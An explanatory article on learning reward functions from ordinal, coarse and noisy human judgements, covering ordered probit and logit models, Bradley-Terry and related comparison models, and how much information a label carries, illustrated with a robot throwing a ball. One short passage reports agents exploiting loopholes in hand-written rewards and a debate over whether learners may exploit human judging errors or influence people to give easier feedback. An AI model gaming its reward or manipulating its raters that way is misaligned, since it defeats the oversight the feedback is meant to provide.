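# Learning a reward from ordinal, coarse and noisy human judgements

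## What is an ordinal judgement, and why learn a reward from one?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. An engineer usually writes the rule that assigns the reward. In reward learning, a branch of this field, the machine instead estimates the rule from people's judgements of its attempts. People mostly express these judgements as an order ("that one was better") or a label ("fair"), and seldom as a measured quantity. Orders and labels like these are ordinal judgements, which rank things without specifying how far apart they are.

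A robot might throw a ball at a goal without knowing where the goal is. A person watches each throw and calls it "short" if the ball lands in front of the goal or "long" if it lands beyond it. If the goal is 5 metres away and four throws land at 3.1, 4.6, 5.2 and 7.0 metres, the person calls them short, short, long and long.

Those calls describe where each throw landed, not how good it was. If the same person judges quality instead, the order from best to worst becomes 5.2, 4.6, 3.1 and 7.0 metres. Quality rises with distance up to the goal and then falls, so a learner that treated "longer" as "better" would end up throwing the ball as far as its arm allows. The robot can infer from "short" which way to correct, but not whether the throw was nearly right. "Bad" indicates that the throw was poor without showing whether to throw harder or softer.

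### The vocabulary

A *policy* is the learner's rule for choosing actions, in this case how hard and at what angle to throw. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states (where the arm and ball are) and actions (what the motors do) in one attempt or a clip of one. A *reward function* assigns each behaviour or outcome a number, which the learner tries to make large. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory. A throw gets a single reward when the ball lands, so its return equals that reward, whereas a walking robot gets a reward at every step. A *reward model* is a reward function fitted to human judgements, usually a neural network.

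The model may score something different from what the person sees. Daniel, Viering and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning*, note that the reward in real robot tasks often depends on a few features of the outcome, such as the closest distance to a goal, so they fit their model to those features and ignore the rest of the motion. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), show people clips of one to two seconds and assume that a person tends to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Such a judgement compares only the totals, so the fitting procedure has to infer the reward for each step.

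An engineer who knew where the goal was could write the throwing reward in one line, as minus the distance from the landing point to the goal. A learner with only the four calls can work out that the goal lies between 4.6 and 5.2 metres, provided the person made no mistake. To turn that range into a reward function, the learner must also assume how fast quality falls with distance from the goal, because calls of "short" or "long" give no information about that.

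### Why designers turned to judgements

Most tasks have no such one-line reward. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where somebody would have to compute success from the robot's sensor readings. A simple approximation of the reward often produces behaviour that scores well but doesn't do what was intended. Writing a good reward is hard even for well-studied tasks such as grasping. Researchers had devised various measures of how stable a robot's grasp is, but Daniel and colleagues report that grasps a person taught by guiding the arm by hand did better than grasps built on those measures. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) collects cases of learners that found loopholes in hand-written rewards, including agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards.

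Another way around the problem is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine infers the reward from demonstrations of the task. This requires someone who can perform the task with the robot's body. Daniel and colleagues say that throwing a basketball is hard to demonstrate to a robot, and Christiano and colleagues say the same of tasks for robots with many joints and a non-human shape. Kaufmann and colleagues add that it is hard for such a learner to outperform its demonstrator, and that what people demonstrate often differs from what they would want a machine to do.

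Judging an attempt takes less skill than demonstrating one. Someone who could never steer a robot arm through a good throw can still see where the ball landed. But a learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is more than anyone will watch. This is the practical reason for fitting a reward model: people judge a small sample of attempts, and the model scores the rest. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

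Learning from human judgements does not guarantee a good reward. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether human feedback solves the loophole problem or shifts it elsewhere, because a learner may exploit errors in human judgement, or even influence the person to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

### What arithmetic a label allows

A machine can use a rating of "bad", "fair" or "good" once someone writes it as 1, 2 or 3. Psychologists have long asked whether such numerals can be treated as numbers. From 1932 to 1940, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science considered whether sensation can be measured, but its members could not agree. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are different kinds of measurement. He classified scales by how their numerals can be changed without losing what they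 stand for, and held that a statistic suits a scale if those changes leave it unaffected.

| Scale | Example from the throwing task | Changes that do no harm | Permits | Forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Colour of the ball, coded 1, 2, 3 | Any swap of codes | Counting the most common colour | Ranking one code above another |
| Ordinal | "Bad", "fair", "good" | Any recoding that keeps the order | Taking a median | Taking a mean |
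| Interval | Air temperature in Celsius | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Subtracting: 20° to 25° is the same step as 10° to 15° | Dividing: 20° is not twice 10° |
| Ratio | Distance from the thrower in metres | Multiplying by a positive constant | Dividing: 6 metres is twice 3 | Moving the zero |

The mean of a set of ordinal labels depends on the numbers used to code them, which matters when a learner acts on that mean. Suppose one policy produces three fair throws and another produces two bad throws and a good one. If bad, fair and good are coded as 1, 2 and 3, the steady policy averages 2 and the erratic one about 1.7. If "good" is coded as 10 instead, the order of the labels is the same, but the erratic policy now averages 4. The median is still fair for the steady policy and bad for the erratic one. Reinforcement learning normally maximises an expected return,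 which is a mean, so the choice of codes can decide which way the robot learns to throw, even though no judge made that choice. The labels lack *cardinal information*, meaning information about how large the differences between them are.

Stevens himself called means of ordinal data "illegal", but conceded in the same passage that they often lead to fruitful results, with an error that depends on how unequal the steps of the scale are. Statisticians have objected to his typology more broadly. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson argue that its users never dealt with the classical criticisms and ignore decades of progress in data analysis. This dispute is about which methods an analyst may use. It does not affect the recoding example, where the robot's behaviour changes whatever one thinks of the typology.

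### Ordinal, coarse, noisy

Writers on human feedback tend to run three properties together, and a judgement can have any of them without the others.

A judgement is ordinal if it puts attempts in order without measuring how far apart they are. It is coarse if it uses so few labels that quite different attempts share one. It is noisy if the same attempt can get different labels on different occasions or from different people. A careful ranking of a hundred throws from worst to best is ordinal but not coarse. A tape measure marked only in whole metres is coarse but not ordinal, because its steps are equal and one can subtract its readings. A score out of 100 looks both fine-grained and cardinal, but it may be very noisy.

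"Short" and "long" have all three properties. They are coarse because the throws at 3.1 and 4.6 metres get the same label. They are noisy because a ball landing at 4.9 metres may look short from one side of the field and long from the other, and most of this noise probably occurs close to the goal. Asking again helps against noise but not coarseness, since a hundred viewings of the throw at 3.1 metres will probably yield a hundred calls of "short" and no information about the size of the miss. Using more label categories reduces coarseness but may add noise. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023), one group of crowdworkers gave binary feedback on a robot task and another gave scores on a scale. People who scored on the scale were less consistent when they labelled the same data again. Their scores still helped learning when handled properly, so inconsistency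 alone is a poor reason to reject a finer scale.

### Four ways to ask

A designer who has settled on human judgements must still choose the question. Consider the throws at 4.6 and 7.0 metres.

The person can judge *position against a reference*, such as by saying that the first throw landed short of the target and the second landed past it. This works when there is a visible target and an agreed direction, which is common in throwing or parking but rare in writing.

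The person can give a *rating*, which is a label from an ordered set for one attempt on its own, such as "good" for 4.6 metres and "bad" for 7.0, or make a *comparison*, such as saying that the throw at 4.6 metres was better. Daniel and colleagues hold that people are better at relative judgements than at absolute ones, but note that ranking the newest attempt against the best so far yields only a single bit. A comparison also doesn't show how good either attempt is. Comparing throws at 12 and 15 metres gives the same kind of answer as comparing throws at 4.6 and 7.0, although both of the longer throws are dreadful. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* makes this the main argument for ratings, because comparisons alone don't show how close a learner has come to what the user wants. Letting people call two attempts equal doesn't solve the problem, since a tie between two fine throws looks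 the same as a tie between two awful ones. Christiano and colleagues allow ties, and they discard any pair that a person declares incomparable.

A *graded comparison* also indicates how much better or worse one option is, so that 4.6 metres is "much better" than 7.0 but only "slightly worse" than 5.2. The grades are themselves ordinal, because "much better" means a larger difference than "slightly better" but doesn't specify how much larger.

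Despite the argument for ratings, they may teach a robot more slowly than pairwise choices. *Interactive Robot Task Learning* compared the two formats on cup-and-ball, a game close to throwing in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. Users taught a real robot either by giving single attempts star ratings or by choosing between two attempts. The system that learned from pairs picked up the game faster, and users reported no significant difference in how the two felt to use. A follow-up study traced the gap in learning speed to the performance of the human users rather than to differences between the learning algorithms.

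### A short history

The mathematics is much older than its use in robotics. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone observed that one person comparing the same two handwriting specimens, or the same two weights, gives different answers on different occasions. He supposed that each specimen evokes a fluctuating impression of its excellence (in later terms a *latent value*, an unobserved quantity that the judgement measures with error), and that the share of occasions on which one specimen wins shows how far apart the two typically lie. In 1932 Rensis Likert used a less laborious method, asking people to mark statements on five labels, from "strongly approve" to "strongly disapprove", and coding the answers from 1 to 5. *A Study of the Likert Technique of Attitude Scale Construction* reports that total scores on this simple coding correlated at .99 with those from a more elaborate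 one. That result concerns totals over many statements, which average out quirks that remain in a single rating. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, which gives each item a worth and uses it to calculate the chance that the item wins. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, explains that his own interest came from taste and smell tests, where no natural measuring scale exists and tasters tire after a few samples. In an early data set, two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets. One judge preferred the first diet in 1 of its 10 comparisons and the other in 7 of 10, but the diets hardly differ in the pooled figures.

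Machines began to learn from such judgements much later. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch an agent play Tetris and send it scalar signals of approval. The agent learned to predict those signals and chose the actions it expected to earn the most approval. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, a level the best self-taught agents took about ten times as long to reach. Researchers disagreed on what such a signal measures. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, TAMER treats it as the value of an action under optimal behaviour, while a later method, COACH, treats it as the action's value relative to the agent's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues switched to comparisons and deep neural networks. With 700 answers from people, their agents nearly matched agents trained on the true reward across eight simulated robotics tasks. With 900 answers,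 collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward function was available. But in the Atari game Qbert, their agent never got past the first level on human feedback, perhaps because clips of a second or two are hard to judge there. The approach later became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback and became a standard part of training language models, mostly with comparisons. Ratings have recently drawn new interest. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), who still call reward design a significant bottleneck, propose Ranked Return Regression, which learns from rated trajectories and treats the ratings as ordinal targets.

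## How can a coarse, noisy judgement be written as a probability?

A learner that treats every judgement as correct can fail after a single mistake. If a person calls a throw of 5.2 metres "long" and a later one of 5.5 metres "short", no goal fits both labels. Statisticians handle this by calculating how probable each label would be for a given true value. The learner can then search for the goal, or the reward function, that makes the labels it received most probable.

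### From a landing point to a label

The model starts with a true value, such as the point where the ball lands. The person perceives that value plus an error that varies between viewings. Thresholds divide the range of possible perceived values into intervals, and the label indicates which interval the perceived value fell in.

Suppose the goal is at 5 metres and a throw lands at 5.5 metres. The person's judging error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and they say "long" whenever the ball seems to land beyond a single threshold at 5 metres. The ball actually landed one standard deviation past that threshold, so the error makes it seem to land short of 5 metres 16% of the time. The person therefore says "long" with probability 0.84.

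A third label, "on target", covers balls that seem to land between 4.75 and 5.25 metres. The person now says "short" only if the impression falls below 4.75, which requires an error of at least 1.5 standard deviations and has probability 0.07. The impression falls below 5.25 with probability 0.31. The difference, 0.24, is the probability of "on target", which leaves 0.69 for "long".

The general formula repeats this subtraction. Number the labels from 1 (lowest) to K (highest). Write v for the true value, tₖ for the threshold between label k and label k+1, and F(z) for the probability that the error is at most z. Then

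P(label ≤ k) = F(tₖ − v)

P(label = k) = F(tₖ − v) − F(tₖ₋₁ − v)

where t₀ is minus infinity and t_K is plus infinity, so that the lowest and highest labels have no outer limit. *Approximate Bayesian inference for cumulative probit regression models* (2025) presents this as one of the most popular approaches to predicting ordered labels.

Ratings of quality work in the same way. Let the quality of a throw be minus its distance from the goal. Suppose the person says "good" if a throw seems to miss by less than 0.5 metres, "bad" if it seems to miss by more than 1.5 metres, and "fair" in between. The throw at 7.0 metres misses by 2 metres, so its quality is −2. With the same judging error as before, the person calls it "bad" with probability 0.84, "fair" with probability 0.16, and "good" about once in 740 viewings.

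Because a single value sets the probabilities of all the labels, each observed label gives evidence about its neighbours. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), which uses this model for ratings of language-model outputs, notes that observing a "5" also makes a "4" more probable. A model that treated the labels as unrelated categories would learn nothing about "4" from a "5".

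### Normal or logistic error

Analysts usually assume either a normal error, which gives the *ordered probit* model, or a logistic error, which gives the *ordered logit*. In the ordered logit, F is the logistic function L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so the odds of getting label k or lower are e^(tₖ − v). Raising v by 1 divides these odds by about 2.7 at every threshold. According to *Ordinal Non-negative Matrix Factorization for Recommendation* (2020), Peter McCullagh popularised this model in 1980 under the name "proportional odds model".

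The two distributions have nearly the same shape in the middle but differ in the tails. In the table, both errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 metres.

| | Ordered probit | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|
| Throw at 5.5 m: "short" / "on target" / "long" | 0.07 / 0.24 / 0.69 | 0.06 / 0.23 / 0.71 |
| Throw at 7.0 m called "short", with no "on target" label | about 1 in 32,000 | about 1 in 1,400 |

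The choice between probit and logit hardly matters for ordinary throws, but it does when someone makes a gross mistake, such as pressing the wrong button. The probit gives such a call almost no probability, so the fitting procedure will move the estimated goal a long way to make the call more likely. The logit gives gross mistakes a higher probability, so its estimates move less.

### Locating the goal from a series of calls

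The robot doesn't know where the goal is, but it can calculate how probable its data would be for each possible position g. In the running example the person called throws at 3.1 and 4.6 metres "short" and throws at 5.2 and 7.0 metres "long". If the errors are independent, the probability of all four calls is the product of their separate probabilities:

Φ((g − 3.1)/0.5) × Φ((g − 4.6)/0.5) × Φ((5.2 − g)/0.5) × Φ((7.0 − g)/0.5)

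Here Φ is F for a normal error with standard deviation 1. This product is the *likelihood* of g. It is 0.11 for a goal at 4.0 metres, 0.39 at 4.5, 0.53 at 4.9, 0.52 at 5.0 and 0.26 at 5.5. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the position with the highest likelihood, 4.9 metres, which is halfway between the two throws nearest the goal. The throws at 3.1 and 7.0 metres have almost no influence on the estimate, because any goal near 5 metres makes both calls nearly certain.

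Suppose the person now watches a fifth throw land at 5.5 metres and wrongly calls it "short". This multiplies the likelihood by Φ((g − 5.5)/0.5) and moves the estimate by half a metre, to about 5.4 metres. The robot still has an estimate despite one mistake in five judgements. If the person then correctly calls three more throws at 5.5 metres "long", the estimate returns to about 5.1 metres.

The same procedure works for a reward function, with more unknowns. The values v become the outputs of a reward model, and a computer adjusts the model's parameters and the thresholds together to raise the likelihood of all the labels. In practice it minimises the negative log-likelihood, which is a sum instead of a product.

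### Comparisons from the same model

When a person compares two throws, each throw produces its own impression, and the person prefers the one that seems better. If the throws have values v_A and v_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = F(v_A − v_B)

where F now describes the difference between the two errors. The law of comparative judgment that Thurstone proposed is this relation solved for the distance:

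S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the scale values of two items. σ₁ and σ₂ measure how much the impression of each item fluctuates, and ρ is the correlation between the two impressions. x₁₂ is the share of judgements that favour item 1, converted into standard deviations, so a share of 84% gives 1, a share of 50% gives 0, and a share below 50% gives a negative number.

The full law has more unknowns than a set of comparisons can determine, so users simplify it. Thurstone's *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* compares Case III, in which the fluctuations may differ between items, with Case V, in which all items fluctuate equally. Under Case V, if the errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the difference between two errors has a standard deviation of about 0.71 metres. The throw at 5.2 metres misses by 0.2 metres less than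 the one at 4.6, so the person prefers it with probability 0.61. The throw at 4.6 metres misses by 1.6 metres less than the one at 7.0, so the person prefers it with probability 0.99.

With a logistic F, the same relation becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = L(r_A − r_B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. For clips of a moving robot, r_A and r_B are the returns of the two clips.

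### Ties and grades

People often see no difference between two throws. P. V. Rao and L. L. Kupper added a tie to the Bradley-Terry model in 1967 by placing a threshold η on either side of zero. The person declares a tie when the perceived difference falls between −η and η. With d for the reward difference r_A − r_B,

P(tie) = L(η − d) − L(−η − d)

*A Bayesian Look at the Rao-Kupper Model for Paired Comparisons* (2013) describes the threshold η as the judge's inability to tell two items apart. If η is 0.5, two equally good throws tie with probability 0.24, and two throws whose rewards differ by 3 tie with probability 0.05. If η is zero, the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. W. A. Glenn and H. A. David published a version with normal error in 1960.

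A graded comparison needs more thresholds on the same difference. Tutz (1986) derived a model for strength of preference, with ties as a special case, in *Bradley-Terry-Luce models with an ordered response*. The familiar models then differ only in the error distribution and the number of possible answers.

| Possible answers | Normal error | Logistic error |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | Thurstone, Case V | Bradley-Terry |
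| A, tie or B | Glenn and David | Rao and Kupper |
| Several grades each way | Ordered probit on the difference | Ordered logit on the difference |

*Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data* (Agresti, 1992) fitted both models in the bottom row to an experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. The seven-grade scale ran from a strong preference for one brand to a strong preference for the other. Twelve secretaries strongly preferred brand 3 to brand 4, 13 moderately preferred it and one mildly preferred it. Three had no preference, and one moderately preferred brand 4. The probit fit puts brand 3 ahead by 1.10 and places the thresholds for a mild, moderate and strong preference at 0.22, 0.49 and 1.38. It therefore predicts a strong preference for brand 3 with probability 1 − Φ(1.38 − 1.10) = 0.39, or 11.7 secretaries out of 30.

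The fitted grades have very unequal widths. "Mild" covers 0.27 on the scale and "moderate" covers 0.89, a difference that coding the grades as 1, 2 and 3 would have hidden. But the widths depend on the model. Agresti also fitted the adjacent-categories logit model, which applies the logistic formula to the odds between each grade and the next. Under this model, if a mild preference favours brand 3 with odds of 3.4 to 1, a moderate one favours it with the square of those odds (11.5) and a strong one with the cube (38.9). This model has equal steps between grades and fits about as well, with a misfit statistic of 48.2, against 49.8 for the ordered logit and 54.8 for the ordered probit, all on 53 degrees of freedom. Thirty judgements per pair were too few to show which model describes the judges correctly. Agresti also warns that the same secretaries judged every pair, so their answers may not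 be independent, which would invalidate the standard errors but not the estimates.

### Graded comparisons with a learned reward

In Agresti's model each brand has one number to estimate. A language model can produce endless responses, so a learner needs a function that can score responses nobody has judged. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) replaced the brand numbers with a neural network and kept the ordered logit on the difference between two scores. They call their framework the first principled one for training reward models on graded preferences, although Agresti fitted the same probability model in 1992.

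With K grades in each direction there are 2K thresholds, from t₋ₖ up to t₋₁ and from t₁ up to tₖ for k up to K. The interval between t₋₁ and t₁ means "about equal". For a reward difference d, the probabilities are

P(A better by grade k) = L(tₖ₊₁ − d) − L(tₖ − d)

P(about equal) = L(t₁ − d) − L(t₋₁ − d)

P(A worse by grade k) = L(t₋ₖ − d) − L(t₋ₖ₋₁ − d)

and the outermost grades again extend to infinity. The table shows the result for three grades each way, with made-up thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and their negatives.

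| Answer about A | Equal rewards (d = 0) | A ahead by 2 (d = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Worse | 13.5% | 2.3% |
| Slightly worse | 19.5% | 4.7% |
| About equal | 24.5% | 10.7% |
| Slightly better | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Better | 13.5% | 35.4% |
| Much better | 4.7% | 26.9% |

"Slightly better" has the same probability in both columns, so a learner can't use that answer alone to distinguish a gap of 0 from a gap of 2. The answer is most probable when the gap is 1, the middle of the "slightly better" interval.

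Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together. It stores the lowest threshold and the logarithm of each gap between neighbouring thresholds, which keeps every gap positive and the thresholds in order. Afsharrad and colleagues also try a second objective, which treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question (is the difference above this point?) and adds up the penalties for wrong answers. This objective requires no assumption about how people produce their judgements.

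The thresholds in the table mirror each other around zero. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that this must hold if the judgements are symmetric too, meaning that a person says "better by grade k" at a difference of d exactly as often as "worse by grade k" at a difference of −d. The proof uses the condition in this form, although the printed theorem is worded differently. "Much better" has probability L(d − t_K) at difference d, and "much worse" has probability L(t₋K + d) at difference −d. Because the logistic function always rises, these can be equal for every d only if t₋K = −t_K. The same step then applies to each pair of thresholds inwards in turn. Agresti's model already had this symmetry, because he assumed that the order in which a judge sees two items has no effect.

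Symmetry halves the number of thresholds to learn, but it assumes that people's judgements are symmetric. A judge who favours whichever answer comes first shifts all the thresholds in the same direction, which a symmetric model can't represent. In experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues, the symmetric model often scored better than the asymmetric one. They take this as a sign that people's preferences are symmetric, but the symmetric model may also have done better because it has fewer parameters and so overfits less.

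### Origin and unit

A learner can't determine two features of the reward from judgements, however many it collects. One is the origin. Adding 10 to the reward of every throw leaves every difference unchanged, so the probabilities of the comparisons stay the same. Likewise, adding 10 to every value and every threshold doesn't change the probabilities of the ratings. Analysts therefore fix the origin by convention. Agresti makes the brand values sum to zero, or sets one of them to zero.

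The missing origin doesn't matter if all attempts have the same length. But if a robot can end an attempt early, adding a constant to the reward at every step can change its behaviour, because a positive constant favours long attempts and a negative one favours short attempts. Comparisons between clips of equal length give no information about that constant.

The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every value, every threshold and the spread of the error leaves all the probabilities the same. The standard models set the unit by fixing the standard deviation of the error, at 1 for the probit and about 1.8 for the logit, so fitted logit values tend to be about 1.8 times as large as probit values. For typewriter ribbons 3 and 4, the gap is 1.94 in the logit and 1.10 in the probit.

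In the probit, a fitted reward difference of 1 therefore means a gap about as large as the typical judging error, whatever the task. If a careful person and a careless person share the same tastes, the fit to the careful person's answers will produce larger reward differences. "Short" and "long" calls don't have this problem because a ball's landing point, unlike an essay's quality, can be measured directly. By measuring where each ball landed, the robot can fix the scale in metres and estimate the judge's error in the same unit.

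### Rewards that grow without limit

Fixing the spread of the error works only if the data contain some error. Afsharrad and colleagues show that if a reward model and its thresholds put every training pair in the correct interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by any number above 1 makes the observed answers more probable. The fit therefore keeps improving as the numbers grow, and no finite solution is best.

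With thresholds at 1.5 and 3, as in the table, the label "better" has probability 0.35 for a pair with a reward difference of 2. Doubling both the difference and the thresholds raises the probability to 0.61, and multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 0.99.

The four throws show the same effect. All the "short" calls lie below all the "long" calls, so the data show no mistakes. The best goal has a likelihood of 0.53 with an error of 0.5 metres, 0.78 with an error of 0.25 metres, and above 0.99 with an error of 0.1 metres. A robot that estimated the error from these calls would conclude that the person never errs. Enlarging the rewards while keeping the error fixed leads to the same conclusion.

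Mistakes in the data stop the multiplier from growing indefinitely. A pair in the wrong interval incurs a penalty that rises in proportion to the multiplier, and this eventually outweighs the shrinking gains on the correct pairs. But a large neural network can often fit every label in its training set, including the mistaken ones, in which case the multiplier can keep growing.

Afsharrad and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared thresholds. Large thresholds now add more to the penalty than they improve the fit. This also restrains the rewards for the inner grades, since the reward difference for a pair labelled "slightly better" or "better" must lie between two finite thresholds. As a side effect, when the data contain few mistakes, the size of the learned rewards depends more on λ, which the designer chooses, than on how reliably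 people judged.

The penalty on the thresholds doesn't guarantee a finite best solution in general, although Afsharrad and colleagues say it does. "Much better" has a threshold below it but none above, so the fit to a pair with that label keeps improving as the reward difference grows, even if the thresholds never move. Only other judgements about the same two responses, or a separate limit such as a penalty on the rewards or an early end to training, will stop this growth. Plain Bradley-Terry training on "A or B" answers has the same problem for every pair, because it has no learned thresholds to penalise.

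### Judgements as choices

Besides giving comparisons and ratings, people can reveal what they want by pushing a robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes a single model for many such signals, treating each as a choice the person makes because it leads to higher reward.

The model needs two ingredients. The *choice set* C contains everything the person could have done. The *grounding function* ψ translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a button press. The probability of choosing option c is then

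P(c) = e^(β·r(ψ(c))) / (the sum of e^(β·r(ψ(c′))) over all options c′ in C)

β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. When β is zero the choice is random, and mistakes become rare as β grows. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the fewest assumptions, for a person whose choices are on average within a fixed margin of the best.

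For a comparison, the choice set is the two trajectories and each option stands for itself, which gives the Bradley-Terry model with an added β. The off switch shows why grounding matters. A person who stops the robot halfway through its swing could have done nothing instead. Pressing the button stands for the first half of the swing followed by an arm at rest, while doing nothing stands for the complete throw. The learner can therefore treat the press as a comparison in which the person chose the interrupted swing over the complete throw.

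Jeon and colleagues let praise stand for the robot's actual trajectory and blame for the trajectory the person expected. They cite studies in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. With β = 1 and quality equal to minus the miss in metres, a person who expects a throw at 3.5 metres early in training will praise the throw at 4.6 metres with probability 0.75. If the person later expects 5.1 metres, the probability falls to 0.43. This model is an ordered logit with two labels, in which the quality of the expected throw is the threshold.

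A shared formula makes it easy to combine evidence. If the signals are independent given the reward, the learner multiplies their probabilities, with a separate β for each type of signal. The reward's unit is still undetermined, because the formula contains only the product of β and the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, and analyses the noiseless case, where β is infinite and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward. This simplifies the geometry, but a single mistaken choice can permanently rule out the true reward.

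Ratings fit this scheme badly, because a person who rates a throw "bad" is reporting its quality, not choosing a bad throw over a good one. Jeon and colleagues include praise and blame but have no entry for graded ratings, and they accept that the formalism won't cover every type of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) adds an entry for ratings from 1 to 10. Its choice set pairs the trajectory with each possible rating, and its grounding function maps every pair to that same trajectory. All ten options then have the same reward, so the choice formula gives each rating a probability of one tenth, however good or bad the attempt was.

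In practice, Metz and colleagues fit the predicted return to the rating by squared error instead of using the choice formula. This treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 9 to 10. That was reasonable in their experiments, because they simulated the ratings by dividing the range of returns into ten bins of equal width, but human raters may not space their labels so evenly.

The ordered logit relates ratings to choices. Its formula can be rearranged as P(label > k) = L(v − tₖ), which is the Bradley-Terry probability that the attempt beats an imaginary one of value tₖ. Someone who rates a throw "fair" is in effect placing it above the borderline between bad and fair and below the one between fair and good. Both placements come from one impression and share its error, so treating them as independent comparisons would overstate the evidence.

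## How much information does one judgement carry, and how many levels are worth having?

Information theory measures the content of a judgement in bits. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, and each further bit doubles the number of possibilities. A label chosen from r options can therefore carry at most log₂(r) bits, which is 1 bit for "short" or "long", 1.58 for three labels, 2.32 for five and 3.32 for ten. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) gives this limit as a reason to collect ratings. Its system learns which gaits a person finds comfortable in a walking exoskeleton. Because the number of trials is limited, the user rates each gait and may also compare it with the previous one, which adds at most 1 bit.

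A judgement carries the maximum information only if all the labels are equally likely beforehand. Someone who calls eight throws in ten "fair", and splits the rest evenly between "bad" and "good", gives at most 0.92 bits per rating instead of the 1.58 possible with three labels, and errors reduce this further.

### What error takes away

The information in a label is the uncertainty about which label the person will give, minus the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true value. For two equally likely answers, each wrong with probability p, this comes to

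information = 1 + p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

In the running example, the person miscalls a throw that lands 0.5 metres from the goal 16% of the time, and an answer with that error rate carries about 0.37 bits. At about 0.34 metres from the goal, the error rate rises to 25% and an answer carries about 0.19 bits. The robot needs at least 2.7 answers at the 16% error rate, or 5.3 at the 25% rate, to learn as much as it would from one answer by a perfect judge.

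Error also limits what extra labels can add. Suppose the robot's throws scatter around the goal with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the person labels each landing point from "far short" to "far long". The thresholds between labels make every label equally likely.

| Number of labels | Ceiling, in bits | With a judging error of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.94 |
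| 10 | 3.32 | 1.07 |
| Unlimited (the person's impression in metres) | none | 1.16 |

The value in the last row is ½ log₂(1 + 1²/0.5²). No scale can exceed it, because the judging error removes the rest of the information before the person chooses a label. A third label adds 0.22 bits, while going from five labels to ten adds 0.13. If the judging error were 1 metre, even a scale with unlimited labels would carry only 0.5 bits.

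These figures hold only if a longer scale doesn't make the person less consistent. Yu and colleagues found that it did in their robot task, so the gain from ten labels is probably smaller than the table shows. On the other hand, the table leaves out side information, such as how long the person hesitated.

### Where to aim the next throw

Bits measure the average information in a judgement over many possible throws. *Fisher information* measures how much can be learned about the goal's position from a single call, based on how sharply the probability of the call changes as the assumed position changes. Fisher information adds up across independent calls, and with many calls the variance of the best estimate is about 1 divided by the total.

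Suppose a throw lands at x, the goal is at g, and the judging error has standard deviation σ. Write d = (x − g)/σ for the distance from the goal in units of the judging error. A "short" or "long" call then has Fisher information

φ(d)² / (σ² Φ(d)(1 − Φ(d)))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. If the person could report their impression in metres, with the same error, each report would have information 1/σ². The table shows what fraction of this survives when the person gives a label instead. The five labels have borders at 0.5 and 1.5 judging errors on either side of the goal.

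| Distance from the goal, in judging errors | "Short" or "long" | Five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 91% |
| 1 | 44% | 86% |
| 2 | 13% | 64% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 27% |

At the goal, the fraction for two labels is exactly 2/π, so about 157 calls carry as much information as 100 noisy readings in metres. Replacing a measurement with a crude label therefore loses surprisingly little information there. Two standard deviations from the goal, it takes nearly eight calls to match one reading, and at three it takes about 69. The person is almost always right about such distant throws, but the robot learns little from the call because it could have predicted it.

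This is why the throws at 3.1 and 7.0 metres hardly affected the robot's estimate. With the goal at 5 metres, the calls on the four original throws are together worth 1.1 readings, whereas four throws at the goal would be worth 2.5. A robot that can choose its throws should therefore aim near its current estimate of the goal and revise the estimate after each call. Extra labels help most when a robot can't aim well, since they add about a quarter of a reading for a throw at the goal but half a reading for one that lands two judging errors away.

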